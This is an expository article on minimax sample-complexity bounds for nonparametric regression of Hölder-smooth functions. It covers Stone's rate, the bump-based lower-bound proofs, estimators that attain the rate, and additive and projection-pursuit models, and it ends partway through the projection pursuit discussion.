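# Minimax sample-complexity bounds for Hölder-smooth functions in high dimension, and why deep learning seems to need far less data

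## The estimation problem, smoothness and what the bound says

Nonparametric regression estimates an unknown function from noisy examples of its values while assuming very little about the function's form. Examples include predicting tomorrow's temperature from today's instrument readings and scoring a photograph from its pixel values. The sample complexity of such a problem is the number of examples needed to reach a given accuracy. By 1982, statisticians had shown that when the function is known only to be smooth, this number grows exponentially with the number of input coordinates, yet deep neural networks seem to need far fewer examples.

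### The regression model and its error

The data are n independent pairs (X₁, Y₁), …, (Xₙ, Yₙ). Each input Xᵢ is a list of d numbers, where d is the ambient dimension (for a photograph, the count of pixel values). Each output is a single number,

Yᵢ = f(Xᵢ) + ξᵢ,

in which f is the unknown function and the noise ξᵢ averages to zero. So f(x) is the average output over all cases that share the input x. A parametric method assumes a formula for f with a few unknown coefficients, a straight line for instance. The trouble with this, as Györfi (2018), in *Nonparametric Estimations and Predictions*, points out, is that no amount of data repairs a wrong formula. Nonparametric regression drops the formula and assumes only that f belongs to some broad class.

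Györfi's running example has one input coordinate and 200 simulated points, with inputs between −1 and 1, scattered around a curve made of four polynomial pieces. The curve stays between 0.5 and 1.125, the noise has a standard deviation between 0.1 and 0.3, and a reader cannot make out the curve by looking at the points. The root-mean-square error, written ε from here on, measures how far an estimate is from the true curve. It is the square root of the average squared vertical gap between the two, with more weight where inputs fall more often. A gap of 0.1 everywhere gives ε = 0.1, and so does a gap of 1 over one hundredth of the inputs and zero elsewhere. One of Györfi's estimates divides the axis into cells of width 0.03 and uses the average output in each cell. Each cell holds only about three points, which is too few to average out the noise. The mean squared error is 0.062, so ε is about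 0.25.

Squaring the gaps keeps the mathematics simple. It also makes the average squared error in predicting a new Y equal to ε² plus the variance of the noise. Predicting with the true f would still have the noise variance as its error, so more data can remove only the ε² part.

### Hölder smoothness

Some assumption on f is unavoidable. Györfi notes that without one, any estimator can converge arbitrarily slowly. The usual assumption is Hölder smoothness, which has a degree s > 0 and a constant L. For s up to 1 the condition is

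|f(x) − f(z)| ≤ L · ‖x − z‖^s for all x and z,

where ‖x − z‖ is the distance between the two inputs. At s = 1 this is the Lipschitz condition: no slope steeper than L. The function |x| satisfies it with L = 1, corner and all. The square root of x on the interval from 0 to 1 does not, whatever the L, because its slope is infinite at zero; it belongs to the class with s = 1/2. A function with a jump belongs to none of these classes, and Györfi's example curve happens to have one, at x = −0.5, where it drops from 1.125 to 0.625.

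For larger s the condition moves to the derivatives. Tsybakov (2009), in *Introduction to Nonparametric Estimation*, takes ℓ to be the largest integer strictly less than s and requires

|f^(ℓ)(x) − f^(ℓ)(z)| ≤ L · |x − z|^(s−ℓ),

where f^(ℓ) is the ℓ-th derivative. With s = 2 we get ℓ = 1, so the slope itself must be Lipschitz. The function x² qualifies with L = 2. The function |x| fails, since its slope jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. In d dimensions the same condition applies to every partial derivative of order ℓ. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Minkowski Dimension of Deep Nonparametric Regression*, also cap the size of f and of its lower derivatives, which rules out functions that are smooth but enormous.

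### Estimators and minimax risk

An estimator is any rule that turns the n pairs into a function f̂, such as averaging the outputs of nearby points or training a neural network with a fixed architecture, optimiser and stopping rule.

To compare estimators, Nemirovski, in *Topics in Non-Parametric Statistics*, starts from the risk of f̂ at a particular f, which is the root-mean-square distance between them with the squared distance averaged over random draws of the data. This depends on f, which nobody knows, so Nemirovski takes the largest risk over the whole class and calls it the worst-case risk of the estimator. The minimax risk is the lowest worst-case risk that any estimator can attain:

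R*(n) = inf over f̂ of [ sup over f in the class of (E‖f̂ − f‖²)^(1/2) ].

Here "sup" picks out the worst function, "inf" the best estimator, and E is the average over data sets.

A lower bound on R*(n) therefore applies to every estimator, including those too slow to run in practice. For each estimator, the class contains at least one function on which the error is at least as large as the bound. This holds even if the estimator's designer knows s, L and the noise level in advance.

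The order of the two operations matters, though, because different estimators may fail on different functions, and no single function is hard for all of them. For example, an estimator that ignores the data and always returns x² has zero error when f is x². A minimax lower bound therefore implies nothing about the error of a given estimator on one given function, such as the function from photographs to labels. Nemirovski mentions the alternative of averaging the risk over a probability distribution on functions, but reasonably sets it aside because infinite-dimensional classes usually come with no natural distribution. This leaves the theory dealing with the worst function in the class, which may be nothing like the functions people want to learn.

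### From a rate to a sample size

The theorem itself is short. Stone (1982), in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*, proved under regularity conditions that the best attainable error for s-smooth functions of d variables falls as n^(−s/(2s+d)). Statisticians usually quote the square of this:

squared error of order n^(−2s/(2s+d)).

"Of order" means that some estimator achieves this rate over the whole class and no estimator achieves a better one. The proof of the second claim constructs functions that cannot be told apart using the data. Stone's result also covers the average absolute error, with the same exponent, and the maximum error over a bounded region, where the rate is worse only by a logarithmic factor.

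Turning the rate into a sample size takes a few lines of algebra. By the lower-bound half of the theorem, the worst-case squared error of every estimator is at least c · n^(−2s/(2s+d)), where c depends on d, s, L and the noise. An estimator can reach accuracy ε over the whole class only if

c · n^(−2s/(2s+d)) ≤ ε².

Set c = 1 and take square roots:

n^(−s/(2s+d)) ≤ ε.

Take reciprocals, which reverses the inequality:

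n^(s/(2s+d)) ≥ 1/ε.

Raise both sides to the power (2s+d)/s:

n ≥ ε^(−(2s+d)/s) = ε^(−(2+d/s)).

*Nonparametric Regression on Low-Dimensional Manifolds using Deep ReLU Networks* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) gives the bound in this form. Restoring c multiplies the right-hand side by c^((2s+d)/(2s)), which is exponential in d/s. Setting c to 1 therefore still shows how the formula behaves, but a number calculated that way may be far off in high dimension.

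The exponent depends on whether ε denotes the root-mean-square error, as above, or the squared error. *Nonparametric Regression* (Tibshirani and Wasserman, 2019) uses the squared error and obtains n ≥ ε^(−(2+d)/2) for Lipschitz functions, which halves the exponent. At d = 10 and ε = 0.1, this formula gives 10^6, while the one above gives 10^12. Both are right, because a squared error of 0.1 is a root-mean-square error of about 0.32, a much looser target. The lecture notes *Minimax Theory* define sample complexity as the smallest n at which the minimax risk is at most ε. They measure regression error by squared distance, so the halved exponent applies there too.

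### How the number moves with accuracy, dimension and smoothness

With all constants set to 1, the formula gives these values:

| d | s | d/s | n at ε = 0.1 | Factor on n when ε halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10^3 | 8 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 10^5 | 32 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 10^12 | 4,096 |
| 10 | 2 | 5 | 10^7 | 128 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 10^102 | about 5 × 10^30 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 10^12 | 4,096 |

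The last column is 2^(2+d/s), the factor by which the sample size must grow to halve the error. For a Lipschitz function (s = 1), this factor is 8 in one dimension, which is inconvenient but manageable, and 4,096 in ten dimensions.

Dimension and smoothness enter the bound only through their ratio, so a function of 100 variables with s = 10 needs the same n as a function of 10 variables with s = 1. To hold n fixed, smoothness has to grow in proportion to dimension. A function of 1,000 variables stays at 10^12 samples only if s = 100, which puts a condition on its partial derivatives of order 99. It is hard to think of a practical reason to believe this about an unknown function. Zhang and colleagues assume s < d throughout and remark that smoothness beyond d would be unusual when d is large.

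A simple case that Nemirovski works out helps explain the exponent 2 + d/s. The function f is Lipschitz on the interval from 0 to 1, with L = 1, and is observed at 1,000 equally spaced inputs with noise of standard deviation 1. The estimate of f(x) is the average output in a window of width h around x. Across the window f changes by at most h, so averaging distorts the estimate by at most h. The window holds 1,000h points, so the noise in the average has standard deviation 1/√(1,000h). Widening the window reduces this noise but raises the bound on the distortion. The two are equal at h = 0.1, where each is 0.1 and the window holds 100 points. Ten such windows cover the interval, which gives 10 × 100 = 1,000 points, the first entry in the table.

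The same count works in general. Reducing the noise to ε takes about ε^(−2) points per cell, which accounts for the 2 in the exponent. Reducing the distortion to ε takes cells of width about ε^(1/s), and a d-dimensional cube contains about ε^(−d/s) of those. For s above 1, the estimator has to fit a polynomial in each cell instead of a constant. An s-smooth function stays within order h^s of its Taylor polynomial over a distance h, so the cells can be wider for smoother functions. At d = 10, s = 1 and ε = 0.1, the estimator needs about 100 points in each of 10^10 cells.

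### Empty neighbourhoods and the curse of dimensionality

A million points in those ten dimensions would occupy at most one cell in 10,000. Tibshirani and Wasserman show that, for inputs spread evenly over the unit cube, the k nearest points to a typical x lie within a distance of about (k/n)^(1/d), up to a constant factor. With a million points, the formula gives a distance to the nearest point of 0.000001 in one dimension, 0.25 in ten and 0.87 in a hundred. The cube's sides have length 1, so in a hundred dimensions even the nearest point is too far away to be a useful neighbour.

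If f is Lipschitz with constant L, then f(x) differs from the value at the nearest observed point by at most L times the distance between them. When that distance is large, very different functions fit the data equally well, and a better algorithm does not help because the sample lacks the information needed to distinguish them.

Statisticians call this exponential growth in d the curse of dimensionality. Richard Bellman coined the phrase in 1957 in work on dynamic programming, a method for optimising sequences of decisions. Bellman (1954) had already written of a "price of excessive dimensionality". He was concerned with computation. A grid with spacing 0.01 has 100 points on the unit interval but 10^20 in the ten-dimensional unit cube, too many for a program to visit in practice. In statistics the main constraint is the amount of data, but the number of cells grows in the same way.

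The curse can look mild when the dimension is small and the accuracy modest. The lecture page *The curse of dimensionality* has a table for density estimation (estimating the probability distribution of the inputs), which obeys the same rate. With s = 2, matching the accuracy of 100 samples in one dimension takes 251 samples in two dimensions, 10,000 in six and 63,096 in eight. Each added dimension multiplies the required sample size by about 2.5. In the formula above, this factor is ε^(−1/s), so the table corresponds to an ε of roughly 0.16. At ε = 0.01 and the same smoothness, the factor would be 10.

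Stone's rate is optimal, so achieving a faster one requires assumptions beyond smoothness. *On the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized deep neural network regression* (2025) makes these assumptions about the structure of the function. Tibshirani and Wasserman likewise suppose that when prediction works in high dimension, it is because the true function satisfies stronger conditions than smoothness. Chen and colleagues instead make assumptions about the inputs, which may fill only a small part of the space.

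Neural networks reached low error on images with tens of thousands of coordinates after training on about a million examples. The formula, read literally, requires a number of examples with thousands of digits or more, which is why the bound became a puzzle for deep learning. Either the functions and data found in practice have far more structure than "s-smooth in d variables" implies, or the formula poorly predicts how many examples are needed at the accuracies people care about.

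## How the lower bound was proved, 1959 to 1982

The proof of Stone's lower bound uses two ideas from outside statistics, both dating from 1959. Kolmogorov and Tikhomirov (1959), in *ε-entropy and ε-capacity of sets in function spaces*, counted how many smooth functions can be distinguished by measurements of limited accuracy. Nikolai Bakhvalov, while studying numerical integration, constructed different smooth functions that agree at every point where an algorithm has evaluated them. Statisticians extended these ideas to noisy data in the 1970s.

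### Counting functions and hiding bumps

One measure of the size of a class of functions is the largest number of its members that can be chosen so that every two are more than ε apart. The logarithm of this number is a form of metric entropy, and is roughly the amount of information needed to specify one member of the class to accuracy ε. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, Kolmogorov originally defined such a quantity to study whether functions of three or more variables are compositions of functions of fewer variables.

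For s-smooth functions on the d-dimensional unit cube, the metric entropy is of order ε^(−d/s). A small case shows why. On the interval from 0 to 1, a path can start at height zero and climb or fall with slope 1 on each of ten pieces of length 0.1. There are 2^10 = 1,024 such paths, all Lipschitz with L = 1, and any two are 0.2 apart by the end of the first piece where they differ. The ten-dimensional cube has 10^10 cells of side 0.1, and a function can have a small hill or a small hollow in each cell independently, which gives 2^(10^10) functions, a number with about three billion digits.

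Greater smoothness reduces the number of cells. An s-smooth function needs a width of about ε^(1/s) to rise by ε and come back down smoothly, so about ε^(−d/s) hills fit into the cube, and the logarithm of the number of up-and-down patterns is proportional to ε^(−d/s). The logarithm of the number of distinguishable functions in the whole class cannot be much larger, because one Taylor polynomial per cell already describes each function to within order ε.

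Bakhvalov used the hills, or bump functions, differently. Novak sketches the argument in *Some Results on the Complexity of Numerical Integration* (2014). Suppose an algorithm evaluates f at n points, and the cube is divided into 2n cells, with a bump of f in each. At least n of the cells contain no evaluation point, so flipping the bumps in those cells from up to down changes the function without changing its value at any of the n points. The algorithm must therefore return the same answer for both functions, and that answer cannot be close to both correct answers.

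Novak also credits Bakhvalov with the idea of putting a probability distribution on the functions and calculating the average error, instead of searching for the worst function. All known lower bounds for randomised algorithms use this step. It works because the worst-case error is at least as large as the average, and the average is much easier to calculate.

Bakhvalov's setting has no noise, so one evaluation near the centre of a bump reveals whether it points up or down. With noise, this takes many samples, so a much larger bump can go undetected even when there are samples throughout it.

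The first lower bounds that allowed for randomness in the data were for probability densities. Stone (1980), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Estimators*, lists 1972 results by R. H. Farrell and N. N. Chentsov, along with results by several others. In 1977 and 1978, Ildar Ibragimov and Rafail Khasminskii borrowed Fano's inequality from information theory, where it limits how reliably a receiver can identify which of many messages was sent over a noisy channel. In their version, the unknown function is the message and the data are the received signal. Yang and Barron (1999), in *Information-Theoretic Determination of Minimax Rates of Convergence*, credit them with first using this inequality to find minimax rates.

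### One bump at one point

Stone's 1980 paper treated both density estimation and regression, and considered the error in estimating f at a single point. The best attainable error is of order n^(−s/(2s+d)). For a derivative of order m at the same point, it is of order n^(−(s−m)/(2s+d)), which shrinks more slowly because small oscillations in f change its derivatives more than its values.

Two functions are enough for the lower bound. Let f₀ be any function in the class, and let f₁ be the same function with a bump added at the origin:

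f₁(x) = f₀(x) + n^(−s/(2s+d)) · ψ(n^(1/(2s+d)) · x),

where ψ is a fixed smooth hill that vanishes outside a bounded region. (The full proof has two more constants, to adjust the height and width.) As n grows, the bump gets lower and narrower. Its width is of order n^(−1/(2s+d)), so the number of samples under it is of order

n · (n^(−1/(2s+d)))^d = n^(2s/(2s+d)).

Each sample under the bump gives evidence about it in proportion to the bump's squared height divided by the noise variance. As n grows, the squared height shrinks as n^(−2s/(2s+d)) and the number of samples under the bump grows as n^(2s/(2s+d)), so the total evidence does not depend on n.

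Stone makes this precise with the likelihood ratio, the probability density of the data under f₁ divided by the density under f₀. The average absolute value of its logarithm stays bounded as n grows. If each function has prior probability ½, then for some fixed κ > 0, the posterior probability of f₁ lies between κ and 1 − κ with probability at least ¼. Any rule for choosing between the functions is therefore wrong with probability at least κ/4.

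An estimator of f(0) gives such a rule if we choose f₁ when the estimate is above the midpoint between f₀(0) and f₁(0), and f₀ otherwise. Whenever this rule chooses wrongly, the estimate is off by at least half the height of the bump. For one of the two functions, this happens with probability at least κ/4, which does not go to zero.

That still allows for an estimator that is usually much better. To rule this out, Stone places a row of functions between f₀ and f₁, evenly spaced in height. If the bump is low enough, any rule for choosing the right one among i functions errs with probability at least 1 − 2/i. So the probability that an estimator's error exceeds c · n^(−s/(2s+d)) approaches 1 as c approaches 0.

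Stone also checks the conditions for exponential, Poisson, geometric and Bernoulli outputs, so the noise need not be normal. In the Bernoulli case, the outputs are yes-or-no labels and f(x) is the probability of a yes, which must stay bounded away from 0 and 1. The theorem therefore doesn't cover classification tasks in which the input determines the label.

### Filling the cube with bumps

A single bump of width h and height h^s covers a fraction h^d of the cube, so it adds only about h^(2s+d) to the squared error over the whole domain. That is far too small for Stone's 1982 theorem, whose proof needs a function that is hard to estimate nearly everywhere.

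*Nonparametric Regression and White Noise Model* (Liu, 2014) sets out the conditions of that theorem. For the lower bound, the distribution of the output must vary smoothly with its mean, as it does in all five examples above. For the matching upper bound, large noise values must also be exponentially rare, and the inputs must cover the domain densely enough that every ball of radius n^(−λ), with λ below 1/d, contains at least a fixed fraction of n^(1−λd) points. An input density bounded away from zero is enough for this on a domain with flat faces, such as a cube. The lower bound is also stronger than a bound on average error, because for any estimator, the probability that its error on its worst-case function exceeds a constant times n^(−s/(2s+d)) tends to 1.

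Theorem 3.2 of *A Distribution-Free Theory of Nonparametric Regression* (Györfi, Kohler, Krzyżak and Walk, 2002) gives a textbook version for inputs uniform on the unit cube and standard normal noise. Kohler (2013) adapts the same construction in *Optimal global rates of convergence for noiseless regression estimation problems with adaptively chosen design*. The construction, with noise variance σ², goes as follows.

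Cut the cube into h^(−d) cells of side h, with centres a₁, a₂ and so on. Take one fixed bump g that vanishes outside the unit cube centred on the origin, and put a shrunken copy of it into each cell:

g_j(x) = h^s · g((x − a_j)/h).

The factor h^s is the largest that keeps the copies in the class. Differentiating g_j ℓ times brings out a factor h^(−ℓ), and a distance r inside the copy corresponds to a distance r/h inside the original. If g is s-smooth with constant L′, the ℓ-th derivative of the copy therefore changes over the distance r by at most

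h^(s−ℓ) · L′ · (r/h)^(s−ℓ) = L′ · r^(s−ℓ),

and h has cancelled. A taller copy would break the smoothness condition once the cells became small.

Now let

f(x) = c₁g₁(x) + c₂g₂(x) + …, with every c_j equal to +1 or −1.

Neighbouring bumps of opposite sign could together change too fast to belong to the class. Kohler prevents this by giving each bump the Hölder constant L′ = 2^(s−ℓ−1) · L, which lies between L/2 and L. All 2^(h^(−d)) sign patterns then belong to the class.

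A fair coin toss determines each sign. By Bakhvalov's step, the worst-case error of an estimator is at least its average error over the coin tosses. The bumps do not overlap, so this average is a sum over cells, and each cell can be analyzed separately. Even if the estimator is given every sign except c_j, only the samples inside cell j, about n·h^d of them, help determine c_j.

Averaging n·h^d outputs reduces the noise to about σ/√(n·h^d). The bump is about h^s high. The sign is therefore unreadable when h^s is no larger than the remaining noise, or in other words when

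n · h^(2s+d) ≤ a constant times σ².

To get an actual inequality out of this, one can use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much evidence the data give on average for one distribution against another. For normal noise Yang and Barron give it as the mean squared difference between the two functions, divided by 2σ², for each sample. Flipping c_j changes f by 2g_j. Write G for the integral of g². The divergence over all n samples is

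n · (4G · h^(2s+d)) / (2σ²) = 2G · n · h^(2s+d) / σ².

We choose h so that this divergence equals ½, which gives n · h^(2s+d) = σ²/(4G). Pinsker's inequality, which limits how well a test can do at a given divergence, then implies that the two error probabilities of any test for the sign add up to at least ½.

It remains to turn an unreadable sign into an error. Whatever value v the estimate takes at the point x,

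(v − g_j(x))² + (v + g_j(x))² ≥ 2g_j(x)².

Guessing the sign does not help, and neither does hedging with v = 0. Averaged over the coin toss, the squared error in cell j is at least ½ of the integral of g_j², which is ½G · h^(2s+d). Adding up the h^(−d) cells gives

E‖f̂ − f‖² ≥ ½G · h^(2s), with h = (σ²/(4Gn))^(1/(2s+d)).

Since h is of order n^(−1/(2s+d)), this is the lower bound of order n^(−2s/(2s+d)). (Strictly, 1/h has to be a whole number, which changes only the constant.)

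In one dimension, the constants weaken the bound only a little. With 1,000 samples, L = 1 and σ = 1, the argument can use seven cells and a tent-shaped bump of slope 1, for which G = 1/12. Each tent is 0.07 high and covers about 143 samples, and the noise in the average of those samples has a standard deviation of 0.08. It follows that every estimator has a worst-case root-mean-square error of at least 0.029. With the same number of samples, the simple moving average in Nemirovski's example has an error of at most about 0.14, so the minimax risk is between 0.029 and about 0.14.

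### Assouad, Fano and the entropy equation

Assouad's lemma reduces the estimation problem to a separate test in every cell. Fano's inequality gives the same rate by using a single test to distinguish between sign patterns across all the cells. For m cells, with m at least 8, a standard result from coding theory guarantees a set of at least 2^(m/8) patterns in which any two differ in at least m/8 cells. The root-mean-square distance between any two of the corresponding functions is then at least a constant times h^s.

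If N functions are equally likely, Fano's inequality gives

probability of picking the wrong one ≥ 1 − (I + log 2)/log N,

where I is the mutual information, the average amount that the data reveal about which function is the true one. Here log N is of order h^(−d), the number of cells, while n samples reveal at most about n·h^(2s)/σ². The probability of error stays above ½ as long as n·h^(2s) is a small enough fraction of h^(−d). This is again the condition on n·h^(2s+d).

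Both methods call for some ingenuity, since someone has to invent bumps that suit the class. Yang and Barron removed this requirement for most large classes. Write H(ε) for the metric entropy. For uniformly bounded functions observed with independent normal noise, they proved that the minimax squared error is of order ε², where ε solves

H(ε) = n · ε².

For s-smooth functions H(ε) is of order ε^(−d/s), and the equation becomes

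n = ε^(−d/s) · ε^(−2) = ε^(−(2+d/s)).

So Stone's rate follows in one line from Kolmogorov and Tikhomirov's count. The left side of the equation, H(ε), is the information needed to identify the function to accuracy ε. With noise of fixed variance, each sample provides about ε² units of this information.

Yang and Barron found a better way to bound the mutual information. Earlier users of Fano's inequality bounded it by the largest divergence between any two candidate functions, so they needed candidates that were both numerous and close together, and had to find a new set for every class. Yang and Barron instead cover the whole class with a net of functions, so that every member is within a distance ε of one of them. The mutual information is then at most the logarithm of the size of the net plus nε². If ε is chosen to make these two terms equal, their sum is 2nε². A set of N candidates with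 log N = 4nε² + 2 log 2 then makes the probability of error at least ½, however far apart the candidates are.

The method handles classes for which constructing bumps would be awkward, such as the functions on an interval whose total rise and fall is bounded. These functions may jump, so they need not satisfy any Hölder condition. The metric entropy of this class is still of order 1/ε, the same as for Lipschitz functions, and the minimax squared error is of order n^(−2/3) for both. For small classes, such as functions with a fixed number of unknown coefficients, the upper and lower bounds from the entropy equation no longer match, and older methods work better.

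### Estimators that reach the bound

A lower bound could be correct and still be far below what any method achieves. For s = 1, a local average is enough to rule this out. The estimate of f(x) is the average output over all samples within distance h of x, and Györfi proves that

E‖f̂ − f‖² ≤ c · (σ² + sup f²)/(n·h^d) + L²·h².

The first term is mostly the variance, and the last is the squared bias (the distortion from averaging across a window). The first term includes the largest value of f² because some balls contain no data points, and the estimate there is zero. The two terms are of the same order when h^(d+2) is of order 1/n, so the bandwidth h is of order n^(−1/(d+2)). The squared error is then of order n^(−2/(d+2)), which is Stone's rate for s = 1.

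Györfi's 200 simulated points illustrate the trade-off. A kernel estimate, a weighted version of the local average, has a squared error of 0.032 at bandwidth 0.03, where it fits the noise. The error falls to 0.004 at bandwidth 0.1, then rises to 0.013 at 0.5, where the estimate flattens the curve.

Averaging the k nearest samples works too. In three or more dimensions Györfi bounds the squared error by σ²/k plus a constant times L²·(k/n)^(2/d). The best k is of order n^(2/(d+2)), and the resulting bound is a constant times

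σ^(4/(d+2)) · L^(2d/(d+2)) · n^(−2/(d+2)).

For s = 1 the bump argument gives the same powers of σ and L, because G is proportional to L². So the upper and lower bounds depend in the same way on the noise, the slope and the sample size, and differ only by a factor that depends on d. A high dimension also allows little averaging. With a million samples in ten dimensions and the constants set to 1, the best k is 10.

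A plain average wastes smoothness beyond s = 1, since it ignores the slope of f inside the ball. For larger s, Stone fits a polynomial of degree ℓ by least squares to the samples in the ball and takes the value of the polynomial at the centre. Since f stays within order h^s of its Taylor polynomial, the bias is of this order, and the variance is still of order 1/(n·h^d). Setting h^(2s) equal to 1/(n·h^d) gives

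h = n^(−1/(2s+d)), and a squared error of order n^(−2s/(2s+d)).

This is the same h as in the lower bound, so the estimator's neighbourhoods are, up to a constant factor, as wide as the bumps it cannot detect.

The fit needs enough points. For s = 3 it is a quadratic, which has 66 coefficients in ten dimensions. If one again ignores the constants, a million samples put about 180 points into the ball, fewer than three per coefficient. The points must also spread out in all directions, or the least-squares problem has no stable solution. Stone shows that they do when n is large, provided the density of the inputs is bounded away from zero and infinity near the point where f is being estimated. Earlier proofs had typically made the unnecessary assumption that this density was as smooth as f.

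The best h depends on L and σ, which nobody knows in practice. Györfi therefore splits the data, computes the estimate for several values of h on one part, and keeps the value that predicts best on the other. For bounded outputs and any δ > 0, the expected squared error is at most (1 + δ) times that of the best candidate, plus a term of order (1 + log of the number of candidates) divided by the size of the test part. This term is small next to Stone's rate, so not knowing L changes the constant but not the exponent.

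### The rate without noise

The curse of dimensionality remains even without noise, though noise plays a large part in the proof. When the outputs are the exact values of f, the best attainable error ε is of order n^(−s/d), so the number of samples needed is of order ε^(−d/s). Noise multiplies that number by ε^(−2). For a Lipschitz function of a hundred variables at ε = 0.1, removing the noise only reduces the number of samples needed from 10^102 to 10^100.

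Kohler proves the lower bound with Bakhvalov's trick of using more cells than samples. He divides the cube into at least 2n cells and gives each a bump of height h^s with a random sign, where h is now of order n^(−1/d). At least n cells contain no sample, so the data give no information about the signs of their bumps. In those cells, no estimator has a smaller average absolute error than returning zero. The empty cells make up a fixed fraction of the cube, so the total error is at least a constant times h^s = n^(−s/d). Kohler measures the average absolute error, which never exceeds the root-mean-square error, so the bound also holds for ε.

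This argument holds however the sample points are chosen, even if each point depends on the values at all the earlier ones. A regular grid attains the bound. Kohler fits a spline, made of polynomial pieces joined smoothly, to the values on a grid, and the largest error over the cube is of order n^(−s/d). Novak gives the same order for root-mean-square approximation of functions with bounded derivatives. So choosing the sample points cleverly gains little when smoothness is the only thing known about f.

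The hard function in this argument changes with the sample size, since the bumps are narrower for 10n samples than for n, whereas in practice the function stays the same as data accumulate. Kohler covers the case of a fixed function with a second theorem, modelled on a noisy version in the 2002 textbook. For any sequence of estimators and any sequence of numbers a_n that shrinks to zero, however slowly, there is a single function on which the error exceeds a_n · n^(−s/d) for infinitely many n. This function has bumps of different widths in different parts of the cube, each set suited to a different sample size. It still depends on the estimators, and the theorem does not show whether typical functions are as hard as the worst.

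### Which assumptions the proof uses

The count of n·h^d samples per cell requires an input density that is bounded above. If the density is at most b, a cell contains at most about b·n·h^d samples, and the argument still holds with a different constant. If the density rose to infinity at a point, nearby cells would contain more samples, and Stone remarks that the rate there would probably be faster. Inputs confined to a curve or a surface have no density in d dimensions, so the theorem does not cover them. The pointwise lower bound needs no lower limit on the density, since having fewer samples only makes estimation harder.

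At the end of his 1982 paper, Stone left open the question of what the upper bound requires of the input distribution. *Optimal global rates of convergence* shows that for kernel estimates the inputs can be unbounded, provided that very large ones are rare enough for a suitable moment to be finite.

The lower bound requires the noise level σ to stay above some minimum. The divergence between the two signs has σ² in its denominator, so as σ goes to zero even a low bump becomes detectable and the noise-free rate applies. The proof also depends on the shape of the noise distribution, but Stone points out two ways around this. If the distribution is unknown and might be normal, the lower bound holds for at least one of the possible distributions. If the estimator is a weighted sum of the outputs, as local averages and local polynomials are, its squared error depends only on the mean and variance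 of the noise.

The least obviously justified assumption is that all sign patterns are allowed. The proof gives the estimator every other sign, but these don't help it determine c_j, because in a class defined by smoothness alone, the bumps in one part of the cube imply nothing about the bumps elsewhere. If the signs were linked, the estimator could pool samples from distant cells. For example, if f depended only on the first coordinate, all the cells in a slab of thickness h would share one sign, and the estimator could determine it from the n·h samples in the slab instead of the n·h^d in a single cell.

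## Smaller function classes with faster rates, 1981 to 1993

No estimator can beat Stone's rate over all s-smooth functions, so statisticians looked for smaller classes that allow a faster rate. This is still the standard response. *Asymptotic equivalence for nonparametric additive regression* (Jirak, Meister and Rohde, 2026) considers inputs that fill the whole cube and calls stronger conditions on the function the "only way out of this curse".

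### Additive models

An additive function is a sum of one-variable functions:

f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d).

Backfitting is a common way to fit an additive model. It starts with a guess for every component, subtracts all but one of them from the outputs, and smooths the remainder against that component's coordinate. It repeats this for each coordinate in turn until the curves stop changing. Every smoothing step is one-dimensional, so if the inputs are uniform, a window covering a tenth of one axis holds about a tenth of the samples, whatever d is.

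Stone (1985), in *Additive Regression and Other Nonparametric Models*, proved that spline estimates of the components reach a squared error of order n^(−2s/(2s+1)) for d inputs, the same rate as for one. Jirak and colleagues have since shown that when the coordinates are pairwise independent, additive regression is asymptotically equivalent to d separate one-variable regressions plus one noisy observation of the overall constant.

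The bump construction shows why. With cells of width 0.1 in ten dimensions, an additive function has ten bumps along each axis, so there are only 100 signs to determine instead of 10^10.

With all constants set to 1, the sample size for an additive function is ε^(−(2+1/s)). For Lipschitz components and ε = 0.1, that is 1,000 samples in any dimension, compared with 10^12 for the full class at d = 10 and 10^102 at d = 100. This comparison overstates the additive model's advantage because the constant depends on d. In the lecture notes *Additive model pros and cons*, the error bound for each component includes a factor of d.

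Yang and Barron's entropy equation gives an idea of the correction. If the inputs are independent, the squared errors of the components add up, so each component needs accuracy ε/√d. A Lipschitz function of one variable has entropy of order √d/ε at that accuracy, and d of them have d^(3/2)/ε. Setting this equal to nε² gives

n = d^(3/2)/ε³,

which is about 32,000 for ten inputs and a million for a hundred. The growth is polynomial. If most components are zero, the lecture notes add, the number of nonzero ones can replace d in the bound. Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu (2010), in *Minimax-optimal rates for sparse additive models over kernel classes via convex programming*, proved matching upper and lower bounds for this sparse case, where the statistician does not know which components matter.

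When f is not additive, Stone's estimate approaches the closest additive function instead, which can be a useless approximation to f. For example, suppose f(x) = x₁x₂, with both inputs independent and uniform between −1 and 1. For any fixed x₁, the average of x₁x₂ over x₂ is zero, and for any fixed x₂, the average over x₁ is also zero. The closest additive function is therefore zero everywhere, and the root-mean-square error never falls below 1/3, however large the sample.

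Stone's paper also proposed a more general rule of thumb, the dimensionality reduction principle. If f is a sum of functions that each take at most q of the coordinates, the squared error should fall as n^(−2s/(2s+q)). *Dependence and the Dimensionality Reduction Principle* (Yatracos, 2004) reports that statisticians have confirmed this for several models with independent observations. Sums over pairs of coordinates (q = 2) can represent x₁x₂, but a hundred coordinates have 4,950 pairs. If every pair may contribute a Lipschitz function, the entropy calculation gives about 2 × 10^11 samples at ε = 0.1, so the sample size can be very large even when it grows only polynomially with dimension.

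### Functions of a few linear combinations

Another way to admit interactions is to let each one-variable function act on a weighted sum of the inputs. Friedman and Stuetzle (1980), in *Projection Pursuit Regression*, which a journal published in 1981, already treated additive models as standard and objected that they could not represent interactions. Their model is

f(x) = S₁(a₁·x) + S₂(a₂·x) + … + S_M(a_M·x),

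where each a_m is a direction and each S_m is a smooth curve. A single term S(a·x) is called a ridge function, because it varies along one direction and is constant across it.

The algorithm adds one term at a time. For each trial direction, it projects the inputs onto that direction, smooths the current residuals along it to get a curve, and computes the fraction of the remaining variance that the curve explains. It searches numerically for the direction with the largest fraction. It then subtracts the new curve from the residuals and repeats the process, stopping when the next term explains too little of the variance.

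The product x₁x₂, on which the additive model fails completely, needs only two terms:

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)².

Friedman and Stuetzle generated 200 noisy observations of this product. The first direction the program found was (0.71, 0.70), almost exactly the diagonal, and the second was close to the other diagonal. Both curves were parabolas, and the program rejected a third term. On 213 air pollution measurements from San Jose, the main direction was roughly temperature minus wind speed.

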